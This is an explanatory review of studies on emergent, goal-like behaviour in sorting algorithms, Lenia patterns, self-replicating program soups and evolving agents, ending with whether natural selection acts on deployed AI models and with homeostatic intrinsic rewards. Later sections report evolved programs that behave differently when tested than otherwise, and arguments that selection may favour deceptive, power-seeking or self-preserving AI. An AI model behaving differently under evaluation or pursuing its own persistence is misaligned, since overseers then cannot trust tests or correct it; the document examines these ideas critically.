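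These figures are roughly what one would expect, given how far each rule can move a number. Under the bubble rule, numbers only swap with their neighbours, so none can get past an immovable one. The two sides are sorted separately, and the middle of the list might read 97, 50, 3, with a break on each side of the frozen 50. Under the selection rule, numbers can jump over the frozen one, so all the others end up in order. A frozen 9 then causes only one break, as in 1, 2, 9, 3, 4. The selection rule is not more robust in general, because it did worse when other numbers could still move the frozen ones. With three frozen numbers, it left 13.24 errors, while the bubble rule left 2.64.

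### Moving away from the goal

The more striking claim is that the lists show "delayed gratification", moving away from a goal for a while in order to reach it later. James's example of a system that cannot do this is two magnets separated by a piece of wood. They press against the wood and never go round it. Zhang and colleagues tracked each list's "sortedness", the share of numbers larger than the number to their left, with the first number always counted as correct. If sortedness falls and then rises, the delayed-gratification score is the rise minus the fall, divided by the fall.

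A list of four numbers is enough to test this by hand. Under the bubble rule, [2, 4, 1, 3] can become sorted in three swaps:

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order | Total distance from final places |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4, 1, 3] | 3/4 | 3 | 6 |
| [2, 1, 4, 3] | 2/4 | 2 | 4 |
| [1, 2, 4, 3] | 3/4 | 1 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 4/4 | 0 | 0 |

Sortedness falls by a quarter and then rises by a half, which gives a score of 1, even though the list contains no obstacle and the other two columns improve with every swap. All three are reasonable measures of order. *TSB001 & a new measure of presortedness* (2025) lists the other two among the measures computer scientists have proposed, along with the number of groups of neighbours already in order, which is another form of sortedness. Whether the list ever moved away from its goal therefore depends on the measure.

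The same is true of longer lists. When two neighbours in the wrong order swap, their positions relative to every other number stay the same, so the number of wrong-order pairs falls by exactly one. The bubble and insertion rules make no other kind of swap. A list of 100 numbers contains 4,950 pairs, and in a random order about half of them, or 2,475, are the wrong way round, so sorting should take about that many swaps. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 2,449 for the bubble rule and 2,483 for the insertion rule.

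They did anticipate a related objection, that anything moving at random will sometimes move away from its goal. They argued that if the dips were a way of dealing with obstacles, there should be more of this behaviour when more numbers are frozen. The bubble rule's average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. The insertion rule's score rose from 1.10 to 1.19. The conventional versions of both programs showed the same trend, but the selection rule showed no clear trend.

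The hand calculation makes a detour an unlikely explanation for this increase, though it does not explain the increase itself. With frozen numbers in the list, the bubble rule still swaps only neighbours that are in the wrong order, so the count of wrong-order pairs still never rises. Under this rule, a number also cannot go round a frozen one. It can only swap with it, if the frozen number is movable, or stay on the same side of it. The paper's example of a detour is a 3 that cannot enter the third place, because the number there is frozen, and goes to the fourth place instead. That kind of detour requires a target position, which only the selection rule has, and the selection rule showed no trend. Freezing numbers changes which swaps happen and in what order, and this alone might make sortedness dip less or recover further each time, though nobody appears to have checked.

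### Why like numbers cluster

Because each number has its own rule, the numbers in a single list can be randomly assigned one of two rules. Zhang and colleagues found that these mixed lists still sort themselves completely, and that numbers with the same rule cluster during sorting, although neither rule depends on a neighbour's rule.

The measure is the share of numbers whose neighbour follows the same rule. It starts at about 0.5, rises to a peak, and returns to about 0.5 because the final order depends only on the numbers' values. In the null model, a simpler process without the supposed ability, all the numbers followed one rule but each had one of two labels.

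| Mixture | Peak with two different rules | Peak with two labels for one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The values in the right-hand column are above 0.5 even though nothing in those lists could produce real clustering. This is expected if the peaks come from individual runs, since a quantity that fluctuates around 0.5 will usually be well above it at some point. The left-hand column should therefore be compared with the right-hand column, not with 0.5. The differences between the columns are 0.07, 0.04 and 0.12. With 100 runs of each kind, these are too large to be chance, but they are much smaller than the differences between the left-hand column and 0.5.

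Differences in how the rules move numbers could explain the gaps. A list that uses only the selection rule needs about 1,100 swaps, less than half as many as a list that uses either of the other two rules, because its numbers jump over long distances. In a mixed list, the small numbers that follow the selection rule should reach the left end early and stay together there until the slower ones arrive and separate them. The grouping would then come from differences in speed, as it does among runners in a race, and not from any attraction between numbers that follow the same rule.

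Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with lists that contained ten copies of each value from 1 to 10. If five of the 1s are fast and five are slow, the fast ones fill the first five places and the slow ones fill the next five. Equal numbers never swap, so the groups remain. Eight of the nine neighbouring pairs then match in speed, compared with an average of four in a random arrangement. In the experiment, both mixtures that included the selection rule were still clustered at the end, with clustering values of about 0.65 and 0.7. The mixture of bubble and insertion, which need similar numbers of swaps, peaked early at 0.63. The researchers accept that differences in efficiency can explain the clustering, although they also compare it to a preference for kin.

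Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast on science and philosophy, criticised the study in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (Hall, 2026). A forum post by vladiim, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, summarises the objection. Once each number follows its own local rule, the program is no longer the familiar algorithm, and researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that well-known algorithms had an unnoticed ability. It applies better to clustering, which requires numbers with separate rules, than to delayed gratification, which the conventional programs also scored on. The study's results could still be correct even if they are unsurprising.

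The mixed lists also show what can happen when the parts have different goals. In one experiment, half the numbers followed a rule that sorted upwards and half followed one that sorted downwards. The lists settled at a sortedness of about 42, 74 or 38 per cent, depending on the pair of rules, which was the goal of neither rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a flatworm containing stem cells from two species might likewise become a patchwork of regions, each with the anatomy of one species, which could be tested in real animals.

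### Lenia, where the whole has to form first

Lenia is a simulation in which a moving pattern must first form and then hold itself together, unlike the numbers in a list, which exist from the start and cannot fall apart. It is a continuous cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update their values by the same local rule. In the best-known cellular automaton, John Conway's Game of Life, cells are either on or off, and some patterns, known as gliders, travel across the grid. In Lenia, a cell can have any value between 0 and 1.

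One update has three steps. Each cell takes a weighted average *n* of the values around it. A growth function converts that average into a number between −1 and 1:

*G*(*n*) = 2 exp(−(*n* − *μ*)²/2*σ*²) − 1

The program then adds *G*(*n*)/*T* to the cell's value and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Growth is fastest when the average equals *μ*, *σ* is how far the average can differ from *μ*, and *T* sets the size of the steps.

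If *μ* is 0.3, *σ* is 0.05 and *T* is 10, a cell with a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6 when its surroundings average 0.3, because *G* is 1. The cell falls to about 0.43 when they average 0.4 (*G* is about −0.73) and to 0.4 when they are empty (*G* is almost −1). Cells therefore grow when their surroundings are neither too crowded nor too sparse. A pattern moves when its cells grow at the front and die at the back, much as the chemical spots in the Gray–Scott model do. With most settings, a pattern either vanishes or spreads without limit.

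Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, looked for patterns that could survive collisions. They combined ten growth rules with different weightings, which gave 132 adjustable numbers, and added obstacles on a second grid. Wherever there is an obstacle, a further rule drives the pattern's cells to zero. An obstacle affects the pattern only by destroying the part that touches it, so the pattern cannot detect obstacles at a distance.

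### A search that sets its own targets

Choosing settings at random rarely produces a moving pattern, so Hamon and colleagues used an algorithm called an intrinsically motivated goal exploration process. It begins by trying 40 random settings and recording where each pattern ends up after 50 updates. It then repeats four steps 120 times:

1. The program picks a target position on the grid, usually a little beyond those that earlier patterns have reached.
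2. It looks through its records for the settings that brought a pattern closest to the target, and in four rounds out of five it also changes them slightly at random.
3. It runs Lenia with randomly placed obstacles and compares the final grid with a picture of a small disc at the target. It calculates how a tiny change in each setting would alter the mismatch, adjusts the settings to reduce it, and runs Lenia again. This is gradient descent, and the program does it 15 or 125 times in each round.
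4. It tests the result on 20 new layouts of obstacles and records the settings along with the average position reached.

The targets have to move outwards gradually because gradient descent works only when the pattern and the disc overlap to some extent. Without overlap, small changes to the settings make no useful difference to the mismatch. The first targets are in an empty half of the grid, and later ones are among the obstacles. To reach the later targets in the same 50 updates, a pattern has to travel faster and recover from damage on the way.

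These targets are goals of the search program, not of the patterns. A finished pattern does not head for any particular place, but it tends to return to its own shape. When Hamon and colleagues erased part of one, it grew back and set off in a new direction, which is also how it gets past an obstacle. A plain disc also developed into the same shape if it was the right size and uneven enough. Smaller or more symmetrical discs often died out.

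### How the patterns performed

The researchers ran the whole search ten times and gave random search the same number of simulations. They counted a pattern as a "sensorimotor agent" if it stayed in one piece, moved, and survived at least 95 per cent of runs among obstacles. These tests lasted 2,000 updates, forty times as long as the runs in the search. The goal-exploration search produced 1,600 settings, of which 486 gave stable moving patterns and 261 gave sensorimotor agents. Random search tried 117,000 settings and found 30 moving patterns, of which 20 were sensorimotor agents.

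The search was therefore far better at finding moving patterns, but a smaller share of those it found withstood stationary obstacles (54 per cent, against 67 per cent for random search). Its success also varied a great deal between runs. Two of the ten runs supplied 183 of the 261 successful patterns and one supplied none, according to a preprint with the same title by Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024).

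Among patterns that passed the obstacle test, the preprint also compares the ten fastest from each search with the ten fastest that people had found largely by hand in earlier work on Lenia. The figures below, apart from speed, are the share of runs that the patterns survived.

| Test | Goal exploration | Random search | Found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed among obstacles (cells per update) | 1.94 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
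| 48 stationary obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per update | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Obstacles moving 2 cells per update | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pattern shrunk to 15 per cent of its size | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Strong random noise in every update | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The patterns score almost equally on stationary obstacles, partly because every pattern in the table had passed a similar test. They differ much more in speed and in surviving moving obstacles. Noise reverses the order, so the patterns found by the search are not tougher in every way. The comparison with the hand-found patterns is also loose, because nobody knows how many settings people tried, and some of the rules were different.

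When the researchers removed obstacles from the search, the resulting patterns moved faster but survived moving obstacles much less often, even compared with patterns of equal speed. Choosing targets at random across the whole grid cut the number of moving patterns from 486 to 110.

### What nobody searched for

The search rewarded patterns for being compact and in the right place after meeting stationary obstacles. Nobody wrote the rules that achieve this, but moving intact past obstacles is not spontaneous, because the search rewarded it. The patterns also survive moving obstacles, noise and shrinking, none of which occurred during the search. But these also disturb the pattern's shape, and a pattern that has to regrow after one kind of damage may well regrow after another.

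The patterns' behaviour towards one another is even less related to the target, since each had developed alone. Hamon and colleagues placed several copies on one grid and found that some kept their separate shapes when they met, although all their cells followed the same rule. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of the penalty for spreading, which would discourage growth next to any extra living cells, including another pattern's. Some pairs travelled together, separated at an obstacle and joined up again.

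In other cases, a collision between two patterns produced a third, which moved and handled obstacles as the first two did. This seemed to happen when one of the original two had just hit a wall. The researchers suggest that the damaged pattern was already regrowing and that the other supplied extra material, which broke off and developed into a complete individual. If so, reproduction was a by-product of repair. They offer this explanation as an intuition and did not test it.

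Some patterns also follow a coloured disc that a user drags around the grid, but only because the researchers added a rule for the disc and searched for settings that made it attract the patterns.

Whether these patterns count as agents depends on the definition. The preprint called every pattern that passed the stability test an "agent". The journal version, published in *Science Advances* in October 2025, calls them "stable solitons" (a soliton here is a compact pattern that keeps its shape) and uses "sensorimotor agent" only for those that also move and survive obstacles. The patterns are precarious, since they disintegrate when growth and decay get out of balance. But they cannot affect the obstacles, and they need no food, because cells in Lenia can gain value from nothing.

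*Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025), a newer version, removes that free supply by keeping the total amount of material constant, so a pattern can grow only by taking material from elsewhere. Patterns with different rules can also share a grid, which leads them to compete for material.

Others have changed the criteria for the search. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life With Foundation Models*, use models trained on images and text to find lifelike simulations, a job that had relied mainly on manual design and trial and error. With these models, researchers can search for qualities that are hard to write as a formula. But a simulation that such a model picks out as lifelike may not be able to repair itself, so it would still need tests like the ones with obstacles.

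## How copying and selection produce survival behaviour without a stated goal

A Lenia pattern that splits off a second individual while regrowing has in effect reproduced. Survival behaviour can also arise through reproduction, because whatever helps a thing copy itself becomes more common. A replicator is a structure or program that causes itself to be copied.

Suppose a computer's memory has room for a fixed number of replicators, and one in a thousand carries a change that lets it make 10 per cent more copies per round than the others. After *n* rounds, the ratio of changed to unchanged replicators is 1.1ⁿ/999. Changed replicators make up half the population after about 73 rounds and 99 per cent after about 121.

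The calculation is the same whether the change speeds up copying, reduces errors or makes the replicator harder to destroy. By round 121, almost every replicator has a feature that helps it persist, but only because replicators without it left fewer copies. Someone who first looks in that round might well conclude, mistakenly, that the replicators are trying to persist.

Selection favours an individual's survival only to the extent that it leads to more copies. A program that makes three copies and then erases itself leaves more programs behind than one that makes a single copy and survives.

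The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and different variants multiply at different rates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies these conditions to AI. Programs can meet them because none requires the individuals to be alive.

### Programs descended from a hand-written ancestor

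*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) recounts how the mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing pattern for a cellular automaton and Christopher Langton later found much simpler ones. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1991, mutating programs compete for processor time and memory. They have no task, but they can read and change nearby memory. Some of their descendants became parasites on other replicators.

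Avida, a later system, works similarly but gives a program extra running time if it also performs calculations. Parasitism arose spontaneously in Tierra, but copying did not, because both systems start with a replicator that a person wrote, known as the ancestor.

A few early systems started from random instructions. In one of them, Coreworld, replicators only two instructions long often took over. When the researchers added a more complex replicator by hand, it died out because of its copying errors.

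### A soup of random bytes

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues looked for when copying begins. Their "primordial soup" contains 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs are in BFF, an extension of the minimal programming language Brainfuck.

In BFF, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move either of two heads left or right, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and start or end a loop. The other values do nothing when run, although a zero can end a loop. Instructions and data share the same string of bytes, so a running program can overwrite itself and anything joined to it.

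The simulation repeats three steps:

1. It picks two programs at random and joins them end to end, making a string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string from the first byte until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters.
3. It cuts the string in half and puts both halves back into the soup.

In most runs, random mutations also change a byte now and then. Nothing scores the programs or decides which ones to keep. But if the first program happens to contain a loop that copies its own bytes over the second, two copies of the first program return to the soup. Each copy can then overwrite another program in the same way.

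The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup, since a soup full of copies compresses to a much smaller file than random bytes do. Replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. One extracted replicator copied itself backwards because its two heads moved in opposite directions. The copy still worked because the instructions formed a palindrome.

The researchers labelled each of the 8 million bytes in one soup to see where replicators came from. The first replicator formed after about 2,350 rounds, but it did not tolerate zeros. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators took over.

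The effect of selection is especially clear in another version, which uses a different language and one long string of bytes. Successful replicators tended to have a long stretch of useless code in front of the short part that did the copying. The computer starts running the string at random points, and starting partway through the copying part usually causes an error. Nothing in the program detects this danger, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the useless code protects replicators by making such a start less likely, although it also reduces the number of copies.

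Even so, these replicators are not autonomous. They mostly copy a description and rely on the host system for the rest, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out. They are also not precarious in the way a chemical spot is, because a string of bytes stays unchanged until something overwrites it.

### Appearing and spreading

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded, for three reasons, that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Takeovers were about as common without mutations as with them, and slightly more common, at about 50 per cent, when the researchers also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance. Only 3 in 1,000 runs showed a takeover within the first 128 rounds, so few soups seemed to contain a successful replicator from the start.

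However, they had measured takeovers, and a replicator can appear without taking over. When they added a working replicator to a random soup, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs. A replicator is on the right in half of its pairings, and then the program on the left runs first and may destroy it.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a correction that two of the original authors worked on, describes a detector for individual replicators. The detector runs a program next to random bytes, then runs whatever the program has written over them next to fresh random bytes, and continues this way for five generations in all. It runs this test nine times. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive in at least three of the nine tests.

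The team then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first replicator.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Soup in which programs interact | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all 256 values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
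| As above, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one program's length apart, so they start at matching places in the two programs. Even 29 million is not very large. Guessing three particular bytes would take about 17 million attempts on average, so a BFF replicator is not much harder to produce by chance.

Drawing a whole new program each time changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also ran a slower process that mutates a small share of the bytes at each step. In the soup, between 1 and 2 per cent of bytes change per interaction. Mutation at those rates needed 200 to 440 million programs when all byte values were equally likely, 10 to 19 million when they followed the soup's own frequencies, and 2.1 to 4.1 million when half of the bytes were instructions. With the value 64 added,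 it needed 1 million or fewer.

At the same rate of change, replicators arise faster in the soup than through mutation that uses the soup's own byte frequencies. Mutation is faster only when someone has chosen the byte frequencies with the instructions in mind. This supports the team's conclusion that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search, but it doesn't show that interaction contributes nothing to the search.

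A replicator needs to interact with other programs to spread, because it copies itself onto them. The team also tested whether replicators have to be assembled from smaller pieces that earlier programs copied. They cancelled any interaction that joined copied pieces together beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over. Some appeared even when the rules banned copying and programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. These took much longer to appear, and 40 per cent of runs had replicators after 50 million rounds.

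How easily replicators appear also depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, has never produced a replicator from random bytes, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. A particular string of 25 bytes turns up about once in 10⁶⁰ random attempts. Many other strings might also work, but evidently too few for one to appear by chance in these runs. Hand-written replicators did take over SUBLEQ soups, so the obstacle was getting the first one.

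### Copying and solving problems in the same program

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added tasks to a soup of this kind. Each program starts as 32 random bytes and runs on a simulated Z80, an eight-bit processor. The 524,288 programs occupy 32 separate grids, or niches, each with its own polynomial, such as 2*n* or *n*² + *n*.

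Before a program interacts, the system gives it three values of *n* and checks its answers. If all three are correct, the program interacts with a probability of up to 1.0; otherwise, the probability is 0.3. The partner is usually a neighbour, but one time in twenty the system picks it from the whole population. The system itself never copies programs, so a program that solves its task but cannot replicate gains nothing, and a replicator eventually overwrites it.

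The first replicators to spread repeated two instructions, one that loaded two bytes and one that wrote them into the partner's half of the memory. They had no loop, so they needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could solve tasks, so the number of solved tasks fell.

Later, a more compact kind of replicator took over. It copies itself with LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory. The copying code takes only about four bytes, which leaves 28 for solving the task. A random mutation therefore has a 7 in 8 chance of missing the copying code, whereas in the older replicators it always hits part of that code. In direct tests, the compact replicators were more likely to still work after one, four or eight mutations.

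Compact replicators also took over when there were no tasks, but more slowly. This comparison probably understates the effect of the tasks, because without them every program interacted whenever it had the chance, which should have sped up evolution. When the researchers disabled LDIR, a more complicated loop evolved to do the same job. This loop consistently replaced the older replicators when there were tasks, but failed to do so within 10 million rounds when there were none.

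### A cost for running time

The researchers also made long calculations costly. If a program answers correctly after *k* steps on average, its chance of interacting is

*p* = 1 − *C* × *k*/512

where *C* sets the size of the penalty. With *C* at 0.3, a program that stops after 26 steps interacts with a probability of about 0.98, and one that runs for the full 512 steps does so with a probability of 0.7. Higher penalties led to shorter runs, mostly because programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer.

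In a minority of simulations, programs evolved to behave differently in the test and in an interaction. One of the processor's memory slots holds *n* during the test, when *n* is nonzero 15 times out of 16, but always holds zero during an interaction. Some programs used this difference to skip the copying code in the test, where copying wastes 32 to 46 steps, and run it in an interaction, where it produces offspring. Others halted early only in the test. This kind of halting was more common when the penalty was higher, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

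Such a program contains only an instruction whose effect depends on whether one number is zero, so saying that it knows when it is being tested would overstate what it does. The researchers had set the penalty to reward short calculations, but it also produced programs that behaved differently in the test than elsewhere.

### Why isolated populations failed

When no programs crossed between niches, no niche solved anything harder than a linear polynomial. Cicala and colleagues then gave each task its own population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in a niche. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the easiest. A small amount of mixing, with one partner in twenty coming from the whole population, worked far better than no mixing or heavy mixing.

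Calculating a quadratic is hard because the Z80 cannot multiply. A program needs a loop that adds *n* the right number of times. A half-complete version usually gives wrong answers and gets no credit. Giving partial credit for numerically close answers did not help, probably because a program can output nearly the right number without any part of the loop.

A program that arrives from another niche may already contain a working loop. Although *n*² looks simpler than *n*² + *n*, it needs a longer program, because adding *n* to a running total *n* + 1 times gives *n*² + *n*, and getting *n*² takes an extra subtraction. When the researchers set tasks in a sequence based on the ancestry of successful programs (2*n*, *n*² + *n*, 2*n*² + *n*, and then two cubics), the population did markedly better on quadratics and cubics than one that began with *n*, *n*² and *n*³. The ancestry records show which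 niches supplied replicating programs, but not always where the code for a solution came from.

The programs did worse at the tasks when they had to evolve their own copying. They solved quadratics in roughly 50 to 60 per cent of runs, compared with more than 96 per cent on average when the system did the copying for them. They solved cubics in 4 to 7 per cent of runs, compared with 21 to 31 per cent with system copying.

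The copying in this study is spontaneous, since the researchers did not explicitly reward it, but the problem-solving is not, because they specified each polynomial and rewarded correct answers.

### Foraging without a reward

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) studies simulated agents that have no tasks or rewards. The agents live on a grid and need water, energy and biomass, the material from which new agents are made. An agent can rest, turn, move forward, eat, reproduce and, in some experiments, attack. It loses health if it runs out of a resource it needs, and it eventually dies of old age.

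Each agent chooses its actions using a small neural network, with about 22,000 parameters in most experiments, that has no memory and does not learn. An agent that has collected enough biomass and other resources can produce a child whose network is a copy of the parent's with small random changes. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, said that mutation is the only way the agents change (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*).

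The "beach" world has water on one side and dry land on the other. Early on, agents wander ashore, fail to find their way back and die, and their biomass stays where they fall. In one world of 256 by 256 cells, this moved almost all the biomass onto land within 125,000 steps. The population in the water starved, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

The biomass on land is a large food supply for any agent that can walk inland, eat and get back to water. The researchers call such trips "mining" and count them as established when the free biomass on land falls by at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran the simulation for 2 million steps, with and without a compass that gives agents the direction they are facing. The table shows how many runs out of four had each outcome.

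| Cells per side | Mining, with compass | Extinction, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinction, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Because four runs per condition is few, the team ran a larger comparison with 192 runs at two of these sizes. A compass multiplied the rate at which populations began mining by about 35 (95 per cent confidence interval 14 to 89) and cut the extinction rate to about 3 per cent of what it was without one. Increasing the grid from 128 to 512 cells per side multiplied the rate at which mining began by about six and cut the extinction rate to about 4 per cent of what it was at the smaller size.

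A simple rule, such as walking west when water runs low, may be enough for mining. Results from other terrains fit this idea. Agents with a compass began mining in all eight runs on an island or an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. They did so in five of eight runs around a lake or a channel, where no such rule works everywhere.

### Why larger worlds helped

The number of agents at the start mattered much less than the number the world could feed. In a world of 256 by 256 cells, populations that began with 128 to 8,192 agents soon reached similar sizes and developed mining about equally often.

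Bejjani and colleagues also tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared 4 runs of the 512-cell world with 16 runs of the 256-cell world and 64 runs of the 128-cell world, so that each set covered the same total area. Agents with a compass developed mining in all 4 runs of the largest world and 15 of the 16 runs of the medium one, but much less reliably in the smallest.

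This rules out simple averaging, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that mining arises in one part of a large world and successful agents then spread to the rest. A 512-cell world has room for 16 of the small worlds. If mining had a 20 per cent chance of arising in each of those areas, it would have a 97 per cent chance of arising in at least one. In separate small worlds, every population has to make the discovery for itself. The researchers give a similar reason, that larger populations try out more mutations. Walsman attributes the lower extinction rate to a large population being less likely to be wiped out by an early accident.

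### Attacks

In an "ocean" world with no dry land, agents could attack, and each attack killed every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker. The victims dropped the resources they were carrying, which the attacker could then eat. Some agents could see a seven-by-seven square of cells around them, and others had only a compass and a sense of what was in their own cell.

In the largest ocean, sighted agents attacked less often than blind agents (1.5 per cent of actions, against 6.5 per cent) but killed more agents per attack (0.73, against 0.24). The sighted populations were also nearly three times as large and spent more of their time eating. In a smaller ocean, agents evolved to attack less often when the researchers halved the damage from an attack, as expected if attacking spreads only when it benefits the attacker.

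Kills per attack is an imperfect measure of aim, though, because blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where almost any attack would hit another agent. In the smallest ocean tested, blind agents killed more per attack than sighted ones (0.85 against 0.78).

Mining and predation arose spontaneously, since neither was rewarded. But the researchers wrote the rules that make agents die without water and let well-fed ones reproduce. Those rules build survival into the world, so it doesn't have to appear as a target anywhere in an agent's network.

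### Whether selection acts on deployed AI systems

Lewontin's conditions can also be checked for AI models in use. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy exactly, and developers often build a new model from an older one's parameters, data or training method. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats whole trained models and their lineages as the things that evolve.

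There is good evidence that openly shared models inherit traits from the models they descend from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines about 2 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish them. Models that descend from the same parent resemble each other more than random pairs do, and the resemblance weakens as more generations separate them.

The evidence for variation is more mixed. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI, because a single large model does not generate variants of itself and random mutation would not improve it. This is a fair description of one model, but developers produce many variants by training existing models further. Most of these changes are deliberate, unlike the mutations in a digital soup. A model can also pass on learned improvements,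 which *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares to Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of characteristics an organism acquires during its life.

AI models undergo differential survival because developers and users keep or discard them depending on how well they perform. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists this among the selection pressures that could become more relevant in future. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans will, at least at first, decide which systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow.

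So all three conditions hold to some degree, and selection in the minimal sense already acts on AI models. Which traits it favours is much less clear. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that deceive others and gain power. The paper points out that in evolution, selfish species usually have an advantage over those that are altruistic towards others.

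Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the evolution of AI is closer to domestication. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can select for docility. Developers can likewise select for obedience, so competition between AI systems need not make them selfish. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

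Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction in a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without that control. They think AI capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. Boudry considers this overstated, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions.

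The BFF soup is an ecosystem in this sense, since nobody decides which programs multiply. Today's commercial models are mostly selected by people, as a breeder selects animals. The Z80 study falls between the two, because the researchers set the tasks while the programs did their own copying. Its test-dependent programs give reason to doubt that a breeder's criteria fully determine what evolves. If users keep the models they find hardest to give up, they will also preserve the traits that make them so, whether or not anyone intended those traits.

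That possibility is still an inference. Family resemblance between models is evidence that they inherit traits, but not that any particular trait led people to copy a model more often. To show selection for self-preservation, researchers would have to identify a heritable tendency toward it and find that a stronger tendency caused models to leave more descendants.

The effect of selection also depends on what counts as an individual. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that the running copies of a model share the same parameters and infrastructure, so one fault can affect all of them at once. When good and bad periods affect a whole lineage together, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of its growth factor, not on the average factor. Suppose one lineage doubles in good periods and shrinks to 40 per cent of its size in bad ones, and the two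 are equally common. Its average growth factor is 1.2, but a good period followed by a bad one leaves it at 80 per cent of its original size. A lineage that grows by a steady 5 per cent per period will eventually overtake it. Shared failures can therefore make selection favour cautious behaviour, even if no copy of the model represents the risk.

It is hard to say when human control has become too weak for the comparison with breeding to hold. Rana and Singh argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators need measurable thresholds for this. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, because a model that cannot reproduce by itself might still be part of a system that copies, alters and selects its agents.

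## How engineers build agents that set their own goals and look after themselves

The foraging agents on the simulated beach had no reward, and it took many generations of selection to produce populations that could use the food inland. Engineers can get similar behaviour within one agent's lifetime by letting the agent compute a reward from its own condition or learning. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward, in contrast to the extrinsic reward for completing a task. Many systems add the two, with a weight that sets how much the intrinsic reward counts.

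### A reward for meeting a need

The theory of reinforcement learning leaves open what the reward should be. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body. They define a drive, *D*, as the distance between internal variables, such as energy or temperature, and their set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

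*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

Suppose an agent has an energy level of 40 and a set point of 100, so its drive is 60. A meal worth 20 raises its energy to 60 and lowers its drive to 40, which gives a reward of 20. Two more meals bring it to the set point. A fourth would raise its energy to 120 and its drive from 0 to 20, for a reward of −20. The agent therefore learns to stop eating at the set point without an explicit rule against overeating.

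In this version, each of the first three meals gives the same reward. Keramati and Gutkin prefer a drive that rises more steeply further from the set point. If the drive is the square of the distance, the three meals give rewards of 2,000, 1,200 and 400, so food is most rewarding when the agent is hungriest. The agent also becomes cautious, because at an energy level of 40 a guaranteed meal of 20 gives a reward of 2,000, while a coin toss between nothing and a meal of 40 gives only 1,600 on average.

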